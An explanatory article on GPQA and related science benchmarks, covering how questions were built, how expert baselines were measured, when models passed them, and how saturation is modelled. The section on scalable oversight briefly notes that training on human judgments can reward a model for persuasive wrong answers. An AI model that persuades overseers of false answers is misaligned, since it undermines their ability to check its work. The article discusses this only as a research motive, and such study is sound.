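# AI and Expert-Level Science Questions: Whether Models Exceed Domain Experts, and How Fast the Tests Wear Out

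## How science questions for experts became a test of AI

Since late 2023, developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have tested them on science questions that only a specialist in the right field should be able to answer. The best-known set is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When it came out in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 39% correctly, compared with 70% for human experts. Two years later, GPT-5.2 got 92%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). By September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's public ranking, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), was just over 95%, and Vals AI no longer ran the test on new models.

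These numbers appear to show that AI systems now answer hard science questions better than specialists do, but whether that is true depends on who the specialists were, how hard they tried, and how many of the answers marked correct are right. If models do outscore specialists, a specialist can no longer vouch for an AI's answer just by looking it over, and an AI laboratory needs a harder test to tell whether its next model is better. It is much less clear that the same scores mean a model can do a scientist's work.

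In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that models would master GPQA "in the next generation or two." A generation is a major step in a developer's line of models, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the term has no agreed definition beyond that.

### What a benchmark is

GPQA is a benchmark. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a review of 24 benchmarks, uses a definition with two main parts, a dataset and a metric, which researchers adopt as a common way to compare methods. GPQA's dataset is a fixed list of questions, and its metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

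Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a ready-made script for running the test, is simple. It gives the model a question with four options, tells it to reply with a letter from A to D, and compares that letter with the answer key. These questions are closed-ended, meaning that each has one known answer, so a program can mark them. Nobody reads the model's reasoning, so a correct letter earns full credit even if the argument behind it is wrong.

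It also means that luck earns credit. With four options and one right answer, a blind guess succeeds one time in four, so the floor of the scale is 25% and not zero. If a test-taker knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Applying the formula in reverse to GPT-4's score of 39% gives an estimate that it knew about 19% of the answers. The same correction lowers the experts' 70% to 60% and GPT-5.2's 92% to 89%. It is only a rough correction, because real test-takers can often rule out an option or two, but it shows how much weaker GPT-4 was than its raw score suggests. Chance also makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. On the 198-question version of GPQA that most developers use, someone who guessed every answer would score between about 19% and 31% in 95% of attempts.

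For these reasons, a score means little without a comparison. Reuel and colleagues want every benchmark to come with the score that random answers would get and the score that humans get. When the humans are specialists answering the same questions under stated conditions, their score is the expert baseline. In their review, Reuel and colleagues gave GPQA 11.0 out of 15, where 10 counts as reasonably good. They gave 5.5 to MMLU, an older and very widely used set of exam questions.

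Benchmarks also wear out. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from September 2025, GPQA's lead author David Rein described how this usually happens. Models do very poorly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the test reaches saturation, when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer show which is better. The top is often below 100%. If 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a chemist who never makes a mistake will score 95%, which is the test's noise ceiling. Rein already thought GPQA was "mostly saturated or pretty close to it".

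### Why oversight researchers wanted such questions

Rein and seven colleagues published *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* in November 2023 to support research on scalable oversight rather than to rank models. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers train models partly on human judgments of which answers are good. Once the humans can't tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one, that training starts to reward models for being persuasive.

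The problem is hard to study before such systems exist. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experiment. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position that everyone might be in with a stronger AI, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

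In a first trial, the researchers simplified the design and used an answer key in place of the experts. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, and another answered 100 reading-comprehension questions under a time limit. Both groups used a chatbot that was often wrong. Participants with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

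One of the five MMLU participants scored 84% without any help, while the other four scored 57%. That participant did better than the model, which therefore had nothing to add, so the researchers left the participant out of the results. The same thing happened in the reading group. Each task had only five participants, so leaving one out removed a fifth of the sample. The high score also suggests that practice exam questions are an unreliable basis for this kind of experiment, since a well-read layperson may already know the answers.

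The method needs questions that experts can settle but a clever, motivated outsider cannot, even with a search engine. MLCommons' catalogue entry *GPQA* lists Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 study, as the last of the new dataset's eight authors. The dataset's abstract, which Belshaw quotes in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, makes the link explicit and refers to future models "significantly more capable" than those of 2023.

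### How Rein and colleagues built GPQA

The authors paid people who held or were pursuing PhDs to write the questions and to test one another's work. Each question went through the same stages:

1. A writer produced a question in his or her own field, with one right answer, three wrong ones and an explanation of the solution.
2. An expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback.
3. The writer revised the question.
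4. Another expert in the field answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled non-experts, whose training was in other fields, tried it with unrestricted access to the web.

A question probably has one objectively correct answer if experts independently arrive at the writer's answer, and it is probably hard if able outsiders fail after a long search. To encourage such questions, writers were paid more when experts got a question right and when non-experts got it wrong. A writer who relied on an obscure private opinion would lose the first bonus, and one who copied from a textbook would risk the second because non-experts might find the answer.

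This is expensive, because pay averaged almost $100 an hour. A rough budget for one question is two hours, or about $200: half an hour of writing, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks, and 20 minutes for each of three non-expert attempts. The whole dataset cost around $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. The non-experts spent longer than that budget allows, averaging over 35 minutes per question, partly because a correct answer earned a large bonus. If they had clicked through the questions for a flat fee, their low scores would not have been evidence that the questions were difficult.

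The writers produced 546 questions, on which experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%. The authors selected two smaller sets from these. The main set contains the 448 questions on which at least one of the two experts agreed with the writer's answer and at least one of the three non-experts was wrong. GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 that nearly all later comparisons use, has a stricter rule. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as requiring both experts to answer correctly and most of the non-experts to fail. The authors made one exception, for questions on which one expert was right and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

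"Google-proof" means that capable outsiders with a search engine and half an hour mostly did not find the answer. The facts behind a question may well be online, but the difficulty is usually in knowing which ones apply and how to combine them. Questions could qualify as Google-proof even if AI models answered them correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question exam from 2025, included only questions that the models of the day got wrong, a requirement known as adversarial filtering.

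GPQA asks users not to post its questions online, so the following question is invented. It uses the same format but is easier than most of the real ones.

> A plant species carries four copies of every chromosome. Flowers are purple if a plant has at least one copy of the gene variant A, and white if all four copies are a. Each pollen or egg cell receives two of the parent's four copies at random. A grower crosses an AAaa plant with an Aaaa plant, discards all white-flowered offspring, picks one purple-flowered plant at random and crosses it with an aaaa plant. What is the probability that a given seed from this last cross grows into a white-flowered plant?
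>
> A. 5/18
> B. 10/33
> C. 1/3
> D. 13/36

The answer is B. An AAaa plant passes on two, one or no copies of A with probabilities 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and an Aaaa plant passes on one or none with equal probability. Their offspring therefore have three, two, one or no copies of A in the proportions 1 : 5 : 5 : 1. Discarding the white plants leaves 1 : 5 : 5. In the final cross, a plant with three copies of A can't produce a white-flowered seedling, a plant with two produces one 1/6 of the time, and a plant with one produces one half the time. The overall probability of a white-flowered seedling is 5/11 × 1/6 + 5/11 × 1/2 = 10/33.

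Each wrong option results from a plausible mistake. Someone who removes the white plants but forgets to rescale the remaining probabilities gets 5/18. Someone who ignores the discarding gets 13/36, and someone who treats the species as having the usual two copies gets 1/3. A web search will find the rule for how four-copy plants pass on their genes, but not the correct answer, 10/33. An outsider who doesn't see that the rule is needed will pick C with some confidence.

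The request not to post items is meant to keep them out of models' training data, which includes huge amounts of text from the web. If a question circulates there with its answer, both may end up in the training data. This is called contamination, and a contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. A request is weak protection, and some later benchmarks instead have a private test set, meaning that the makers withhold questions or answers from the public.

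### From oversight tool to standard test

Within months, developers were using GPQA to show progress rather than to study oversight. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) called it "of particular interest" among the tests for the company's new models and concentrated on the Diamond set, because experts agreed on the answers and experts from other fields could not find them. GPQA suited developers for the same reasons it suited oversight experiments. The questions were hard, there was a human score to compare with, and a program could mark the answers. MMLU no longer left much room to show improvement, since the leading models already scored about 85%.

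Anthropic also found that the scores were noisy. Its strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, gave noticeably different results between runs, so the company shuffled the order of the options each time and averaged ten runs. The average was 50.4% when the model reasoned to a single answer. When Anthropic first showed the model five worked examples, had it solve each question 32 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 59.5%. Situational Awareness gave a figure of about 60% for Claude 3 Opus, which is close to the voting result, so comparing it with another company's single-answer score would be misleading. GPT-4's launch score has the same problem on a smaller scale. It is usually given as 39%, but Anthropic's table lists 35.7%, the Diamond result without worked examples.

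Claude 3 Opus was one of the most capable models available at the time, and it still scored below the experts, as sandwiching requires. The best models now score above the expert baseline, so GPQA no longer meets that requirement. The dataset can still be useful for oversight, because researchers can use its answer key to test whether laypeople reach the right answer when a much stronger AI advises them.

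Some researchers have written new questions for the purpose instead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people have never heard of. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, and human non-experts judged which was true. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy did not improve. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, it was 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

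## How experts are measured, and when models passed them

People quote four different expert scores for GPQA: 65%, 74%, about 70% and 81%. These come from two groups of experts and two sets of questions, and writers often mix them up. Depending on which score is used, models overtook experts as early as September 2024 or as late as April 2025.

### Four expert scores for one test

The 65% comes from the experts who checked questions while Rein and colleagues were building GPQA. It covers the extended set of all 546 questions, before any filtering. When an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, either the expert had made a mistake or the question was faulty, and the 65% counts both as expert errors. Rein therefore wrote in a post on NYU's website that he expected up to about a third of the questions in the extended set to contain mistakes.

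To separate the two cases, the team read every expert's response. In 25% of the disagreements, the expert had described their mistake. That is about 9 of the 35 percentage points, and adding them to 65% gives 74%. This figure estimates the share of questions that are sound, and no group of experts actually scored it. As a baseline for models, it overstates expert accuracy because it counts answers the experts admitted were wrong as correct, and models' scores are not adjusted the same way.

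Sources often misdescribe both numbers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* presents the 74% as the score after discounting flawed questions, but Rein's team discounted the experts' own mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public ranking, gives 65% as the expert score on the 198 Diamond questions, although that score comes from the extended set.

The figure of about 70% comes from a different group of experts. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company compared it with experts with PhDs, whom it recruited to answer the Diamond questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 had beaten the experts but left out their score. A *Nature* news report, excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe: scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model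 o1*, gave their score as just under 70%.

LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, lists the highest figure, 81.3%, as the score of the original expert checkers on Diamond. This figure is biased upwards because Diamond's questions were selected using those checkers' answers. At least one of the two checkers had to be right on every question, so they could not have scored below 50%, however little they knew. With two answers to each of the 198 questions, 81.3% implies that both checkers were right on 124 questions and only one was right on the other 74.

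A simplified version of the rule shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that two experts each have a probability *p* of matching the answer key on any question, and that a question survives if at least one of them matches it. Their average score on the surviving questions is then

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)²) = 1 / (2 − *p*).

Two people guessing blindly among four options would each be right 25% of the time, yet they would score 57% on the questions that were kept. Two experts with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to score 77%. The actual rule was stricter because it also removed questions that the second expert got wrong without making a clear mistake, which raises the apparent score further.

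OpenAI's recruits are free of this bias because their answers played no part in choosing the questions. Their score is the best available estimate of how a new PhD-level scientist does on Diamond. They scored only about five points higher than the first group had on the unfiltered set, even though each Diamond question had already been answered correctly by at least one expert. Part of the reason may be that, as Rein noted, experts in the same subfield can know quite different things, so one expert can find a question easy and another get it wrong.

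### When models passed each score

GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, far below all four lines. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, still scored only about 50%. Scores jumped with the reasoning models. In OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 73.3%, and o1 scored 77.3%.

| Expert score | Who answered, and what | First model above it on Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's checkers, all 546 questions | o1-preview, September 2024 |
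| Just under 70% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI, Diamond | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| 74% | GPQA's checkers, all 546 questions, admitted mistakes forgiven | o1, September 2024, in OpenAI's tests; o3-mini, January 2025, in Vals AI's |
| 81.3% | GPQA's checkers, Diamond | o3, April 2025, in Vals AI's tests |

Only the second row is a fair comparison. The first and third compare a model's score on Diamond with an expert score on a larger, less carefully filtered set, and the fourth has the selection problem.

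Even the second row is weaker evidence than OpenAI's announcement suggested. If the 198 questions are a sample of those the writers might have produced, a score around 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than o1-preview's lead of between three and four points over the experts. Vals AI later measured o1 at 73.2%, four points lower than OpenAI had.

o1's scores on single answers also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI did not break down the experts' scores by subject, so we can't tell whether the chemists scored lower than o1. If they scored close to the experts' overall average of 70%, they beat it. OpenAI claimed only that o1 was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve."

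Later scores leave much less doubt that models passed the experts. In Vals AI's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80.8% in early 2025, just below the highest expert baseline, and OpenAI's o3 passed that baseline with 84.1%. By the end of that year, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had both reached 91.7%, and the GPT-5.2 score matches OpenAI's own figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview version from February 2026, scored 95.5%, and by October 2026 Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. That is about 7 wrong answers out of 198, compared with an average of about 60 for OpenAI's experts.

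### Virology and the rest of biology

GPQA's experts answered questions from across their broad field, some of which may have been far from their own research. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) was meant to remove that disadvantage. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio, the non-profit that led the work, describes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* how 68 virologists, with an average of nearly six years of research, contributed questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it.

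For the baseline, each virologist received questions tailored to the areas they had named as strengths. The virologists could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

Those two averages cover different mixes of questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own set, and o3 outscored 94% of them. On the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the 81st percentile and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 75th. This design is better than comparing two averages because a model gains no advantage when an expert is given harder questions.

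Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, seven months before o1, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Nobody knew this at the time because the virology test did not exist yet. A later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 58% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, well below OpenAI's experts. Models of about the same ability beat specialists on one test and trailed them on another, so no single date marks when AI overtook scientists at answering questions.

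Experts averaged 22.1%, even though experts also wrote the answers. Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists after review, and SecureBio concludes that individual virologists are worse than expected at finding that consensus, while models are surprisingly good at it. SecureBio's explanation is that models have absorbed the written experience of a whole field, so they behave a little like a crowd of specialists. Another possible explanation is that some answers reflect the habits of the people who wrote and reviewed them. SecureBio saw a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

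Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) is broader but has less control over how the experts were measured. Justen ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, including the text-only virology questions and the biology part of GPQA. Without using tools, the best models beat the published expert scores on both of those and on CloningScenarios, a set of multi-step problems about copying DNA. On the virology questions, o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. Justen does not list ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory protocols, among the benchmarks where models passed the expert baseline, though scores on it had more than doubled.

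Justen did not test any experts. The baselines came from the teams behind each benchmark, who had recruited different kinds of people and tested them in different ways. To put the results on one scale, Justen used the formula

(model's score − experts' score) / (1 − experts' score),

which gives 0 for a model level with the experts and 1 for a perfect score. Applied to SecureBio's averages, it gives o3 only 0.28, even though the model scored twice as high as the virologists. GPT-5.2 on GPQA Diamond gets 0.73 against OpenAI's experts and 0.57 against the checkers' 81.3%. A model can thus be far ahead of the experts and still miss most of the questions, as o3 did in virology, and the same GPQA score looks more or less impressive depending on the baseline.

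### How much better measurement could change

The main complaint about expert baselines is that developers say too little about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends that a developer state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. The developer should also describe the test conditions, including any resources the participants could use, and how the human test differed from the model's. If it summarises the human scores by something other than their average or the measure it used for the model, it should explain why.

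OpenAI's baseline for GPQA falls well short of this. In its announcement, OpenAI says it recruited experts with PhDs, but not how many there were, what they were paid, how long they had or whether they could look anything up. If they were a few busy people working quickly for a flat fee, the 70% may seriously underestimate what experts can do. The conditions for the original checkers are better known, but they weren't ideal for comparing experts with models either, because Rein's budget allowed an expert less than half the time per question that the non-experts took.

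Some teams that built tests in 2026 measured human performance more carefully. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of experimental results, recruited a separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, and matched the questions to each person's specialism. Everyone answered twice, the second time with the same background information that the models received. For *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, fifteen students worked alone without books, with 45 minutes per problem and a specified model of calculator. The rest of that baseline came from students' archived first attempts in training, so the conditions were not uniform. The students averaged 48.5%. They were strong competitors rather than experts, and professors might score higher or lower.

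Poor reporting matters less when the gap is large. For GPQA Diamond, it is possible to work out roughly how far the usual objections could raise the experts' score, starting from OpenAI's 70%:

- Rein's team found that experts admitted to mistakes in 25% of disagreements. If more time and better pay had prevented every such slip, the experts would gain 7 or 8 points.
- The researchers behind *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had experts go through Diamond again, and marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable. If OpenAI's experts lost marks on all seven, a corrected key would give them back 3 or 4 points.
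- The margin of error from having only 198 questions is worth about 6 points.

Adding all three in the experts' favour raises their score to about 87%. This sum is crude and deliberately generous, because it assumes that every uncertainty made the experts' score too low. In Vals AI's ranking, the first model above 87% was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and the best models of 2026 are more than eight points above that mark. The claim that models beat individual PhD-level scientists on these questions was therefore shaky in September 2024 but became hard to dispute within a year.

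Correcting a benchmark may help models more than human experts. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited physics benchmarks and found that most of the supposedly wrong answers they checked did not contain physics errors. After they repaired or removed flawed physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on those physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Human experts would presumably have lost marks to the same flaws, so only testing them on the same questions would show whether the corrections widen or narrow the gap between experts and models.

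Benchmark makers used to look for text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that experts could finish within hours but models could not. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded from the models' lead that this approach is obsolete, and suggested that one way forward is to set tasks that human experts cannot do either.

### One expert or several

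All of these baselines describe an average individual, but scientists rarely work alone and can ask a colleague when they are stuck. In *ChemExplain* (October 2026), a chemistry benchmark, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions, so the results allow an estimate of how much consulting colleagues matters.

The eight chemists scored 73.3% on average. But at least five of them chose the right answer on 94.0% of the questions, so a majority vote would have scored at least 94%. Voting works so well because the chemists mostly made different mistakes. On 77.5% of the 414 questions that two or three of them got wrong, they picked different wrong answers. One chemist scored 94.1% on questions from his own specialism, although one person's result may not be typical.

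The researchers compared these votes with the errors of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year. The comparison implies that all 140 of the model's errors were among the 600 questions, which would give it a score of about 77%, a little above the average chemist and far below the majority vote. At least five chemists had correctly answered 125 of the questions it got wrong, so the model missed more than a fifth of the questions that most of the chemists could answer.

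GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model by October, so newer ones may do better. But it beat the average chemist on ChemExplain by only three or four points and would have lost to a committee, so a score above the expert baseline doesn't mean a model would beat a group of experts. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% in Vals AI's tests, more than 20 points above OpenAI's PhDs, but no one has published a committee's score for that test. A well-chosen committee would probably score far above 70%, because at least one of two experts could answer each question.

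### Why Humanity's Last Exam has no expert score

For Humanity's Last Exam, the makers' article in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports scores for models but none for people, not even an average individual's. The exam's questions span over a hundred subjects and come from nearly 1,000 contributors. One sample question asks for a translation of a Roman-era inscription in Palmyrene script, and another is about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds. Reviewers judged only the questions in their own fields.

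It isn't clear what a human score on this exam would mean. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions and chemistry 7%, so a chemist who answered only the chemistry questions, all correctly, would score 7%, and a mathematician who did the same in mathematics would score 41%. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in 2025, which is higher than that chemist's score but is little evidence of its ability in chemistry. The people who wrote the questions would together score close to 100% if each answered their own.

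A more useful baseline would come from giving each question to a specialist who had not seen it before. That would take experts in more than a hundred subjects, and in the narrowest ones it might be hard to find anyone suitable except the person who wrote the question. The *Nature* paper instead reports a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier", which is the combined knowledge of all the contributors. Part of that gap came from adversarial filtering, which lowered the scores of the models of the day, much as Diamond's selection rule raised the scores of GPQA's checkers.

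Human scores for the exam circulate anyway. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper about a method for improving models' scientific reasoning, says human experts average over 90% accuracy. It credits the exam to its makers, but their results contain no such number. No measurement supports the figure, though it might be a fair guess at how specialists would do on questions from exactly their own area. A model that reaches 90% will therefore not have matched the measured score of any group of people who took the exam.

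## How scores climb and how saturation is measured

In Vals AI's tests of GPQA Diamond, scores rose from GPT-4o's 50% in May 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro's 92% in November 2025, but the best score gained only four more points by September 2026. Scores on a fixed set of questions level off like this even if models improve at a constant rate, so the smaller gain doesn't show that AI progress slowed.

### Why the climb is S-shaped

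Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the pattern with a simple equation. They give every AI model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model's score depends only on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one far below it scores close to 0%, and one far above it scores close to 100%. How steeply scores rise with capability depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from getting most of them wrong to getting most of them right, whereas scores rise more gradually if the questions range from easy to very hard.

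The scale has no natural unit, so the researchers anchored it to WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, which they gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gain about 0.55 a year. A difficulty of 1.77 and a slope of 2 fit GPQA Diamond quite well, giving scores of 50% for GPT-4o, 73% for o1 and 85% for GPT-5, compared with the 50%, 73% and 86% that Vals AI measured. This illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because GPQA scores are part of the data used to estimate the models' capabilities.

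With that slope and a steady gain of 0.55 a year, the score develops as follows:

| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.65 | 4% | |
| 2 | −1.10 | 10% | 6 points |
| 3 | −0.55 | 25% | 15 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 25 points |
| 5 | 0.55 | 75% | 25 points |
| 6 | 1.10 | 90% | 15 points |
| 7 | 1.65 | 96% | 6 points |

Capability grows by the same amount every year, but the scores alone would suggest a slow start, a breakthrough in years 4 and 5, and then a slowdown. Bad and terrible models get nearly the same score at the bottom of the scale, as do good and excellent models at the top. Ho and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that we can only compare models while they are in the middle, and that they don't stay there long. Epoch AI, where most of the team works, says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one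 to three years.

The equation also shows that a test becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. A small improvement in capability moves the score about 6.5 times as much at 50% as at 96%. Chance variation is also smaller at 96%, but only by a factor of about 2.5. So a test on which models score 96% needs about 6.5 times as many questions to detect the same difference in capability as one on which they score 50%.

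Esposito and Zhang (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Benchmark Ceiling* by modeling individual questions. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the capability of the best models, because those models all answer much easier questions correctly and much harder ones incorrectly. In Vals AI's September 2026 ranking, the top model missed about 9 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and the fifth-ranked model missed about 12. Both models answered the same 177 or more questions correctly, so those questions did not help distinguish between them.

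### How well the curve fits

Ho and colleagues fitted their S-curve equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted about as well. The data therefore support a climb with two flat ends, but they don't show that it bends the way an S-curve does.

The curve may not run from 0% to 100% either, because lucky guesses raise the bottom and errors in the answer key lower the top. On a four-option test with a perfect key, for example, random guessing gives 25% on average, so the midpoint of the curve is 62.5%. Ho and colleagues mention both complications but leave them out of their main equation.

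It is hard to tell where scores will level off while they are still climbing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted curves to the best scores so far on five benchmarks, using data up to December 2025. For GPQA Diamond, an S-curve fit the scores clearly better than a straight line, and it levelled off at 92%. Within two months, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 95.5%. Krakauer had only eight data points for GPQA. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%, which is impossible.

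New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly all models fail a test, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the test's difficulty. Models may therefore do well on such a test much sooner than the method predicts, even if it appears to be years away.

The biggest simplification is describing each model by a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variation on average.

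Combining many benchmarks can also reveal progress that a saturated test misses. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached a new high of 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's regularly updated version of the scale. But Vals AI measured the model at 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from four months earlier.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

People use "saturated" loosely, sometimes for a test on which models have merely passed humans. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

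If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. The models' scores are close together but still have room to rise, and a new kind of model may score well above the rest. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a benchmark where this can happen.

The definition of saturation does not include human performance. Models can pass the experts and still differ widely from one another. On GPQA Diamond, o1 overtook OpenAI's experts in September 2024, but the test remained useful for more than a year, separating o1 from o3 and o3 from Gemini 3 Pro. Equally good models could also saturate a test while scoring well below human level.

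### A formula for saturation

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the size of gap that chance could produce. They start with the standard error, the typical amount by which a score would vary if the test had drawn a different sample of similar questions. For a score *s* on a test with *n* questions, they use

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*^0.5).

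The textbook formula divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Dividing by *n* would make the standard errors of the largest tests so small that these tests would hardly ever count as saturated. Using the square root is a practical compromise and doesn't follow from statistical theory.

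They then divide the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ by the combined standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²).

The saturation index is exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.9 "very high" and one from 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and count both as saturated. An index from 0.3 to 0.7 is "moderate", one from 0.01 to 0.3 is "low", and one below 0.01 is "very low".

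GPQA Diamond makes a good example. In Vals AI's September 2026 ranking, the best score was about 95.5% and the fifth-best about 94%.

1. The square root of 198 is about 14, so the formula gives the test the precision of one with 14 questions.
2. The standard errors are 5.5 points for the first model and 6.3 for the fifth, which combine to 8.4.
3. The gap is 1.5 points, so *R* is 1.5/8.4, or 0.18.
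4. The index is exp(−0.18²), or about 0.97, which is very high.

With the textbook formula, the combined standard error is only 2.2 points, so *R* rises to 0.67 and the index drops to about 0.64, which is moderate. The same scores can therefore make the test count as saturated or not, depending on an exponent the researchers chose.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They began with 190 that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those with clear scoring rules, up-to-date public rankings and, in most cases, at least five appearances. They then added some from research papers to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, format and languages, and a second person checked every entry.

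By the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them at the very high level. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. The trend with age is not statistically significant, and a difference of 12 points could easily arise by chance in groups this small. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 points.

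The selection of benchmarks may have weakened the trend. Developers stop reporting scores on tests that no longer separate their models, and maintainers stop updating the rankings for those tests. Some of the most saturated old benchmarks would therefore be missing from the sample.

In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests and smaller tests were more saturated. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but it was fit to only 60 benchmarks using many properties, so it might do much worse on new ones.

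Most of the features that people expect to protect a benchmark made no clear difference:

- Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as closed-ended ones.
- Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the advantage.
- Heavily cited tests were more saturated, but not significantly so after the researchers allowed for age.
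- Private tests did no better than public ones, though the sample had only four of them.

Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. That is encouraging for tests like GPQA, but the groups differed a lot in age, and Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert-driven design may help.

### How far to trust the index

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the way benchmarks were categorized. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they changed it to 0, which ignores test size, 23.3% did. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did.

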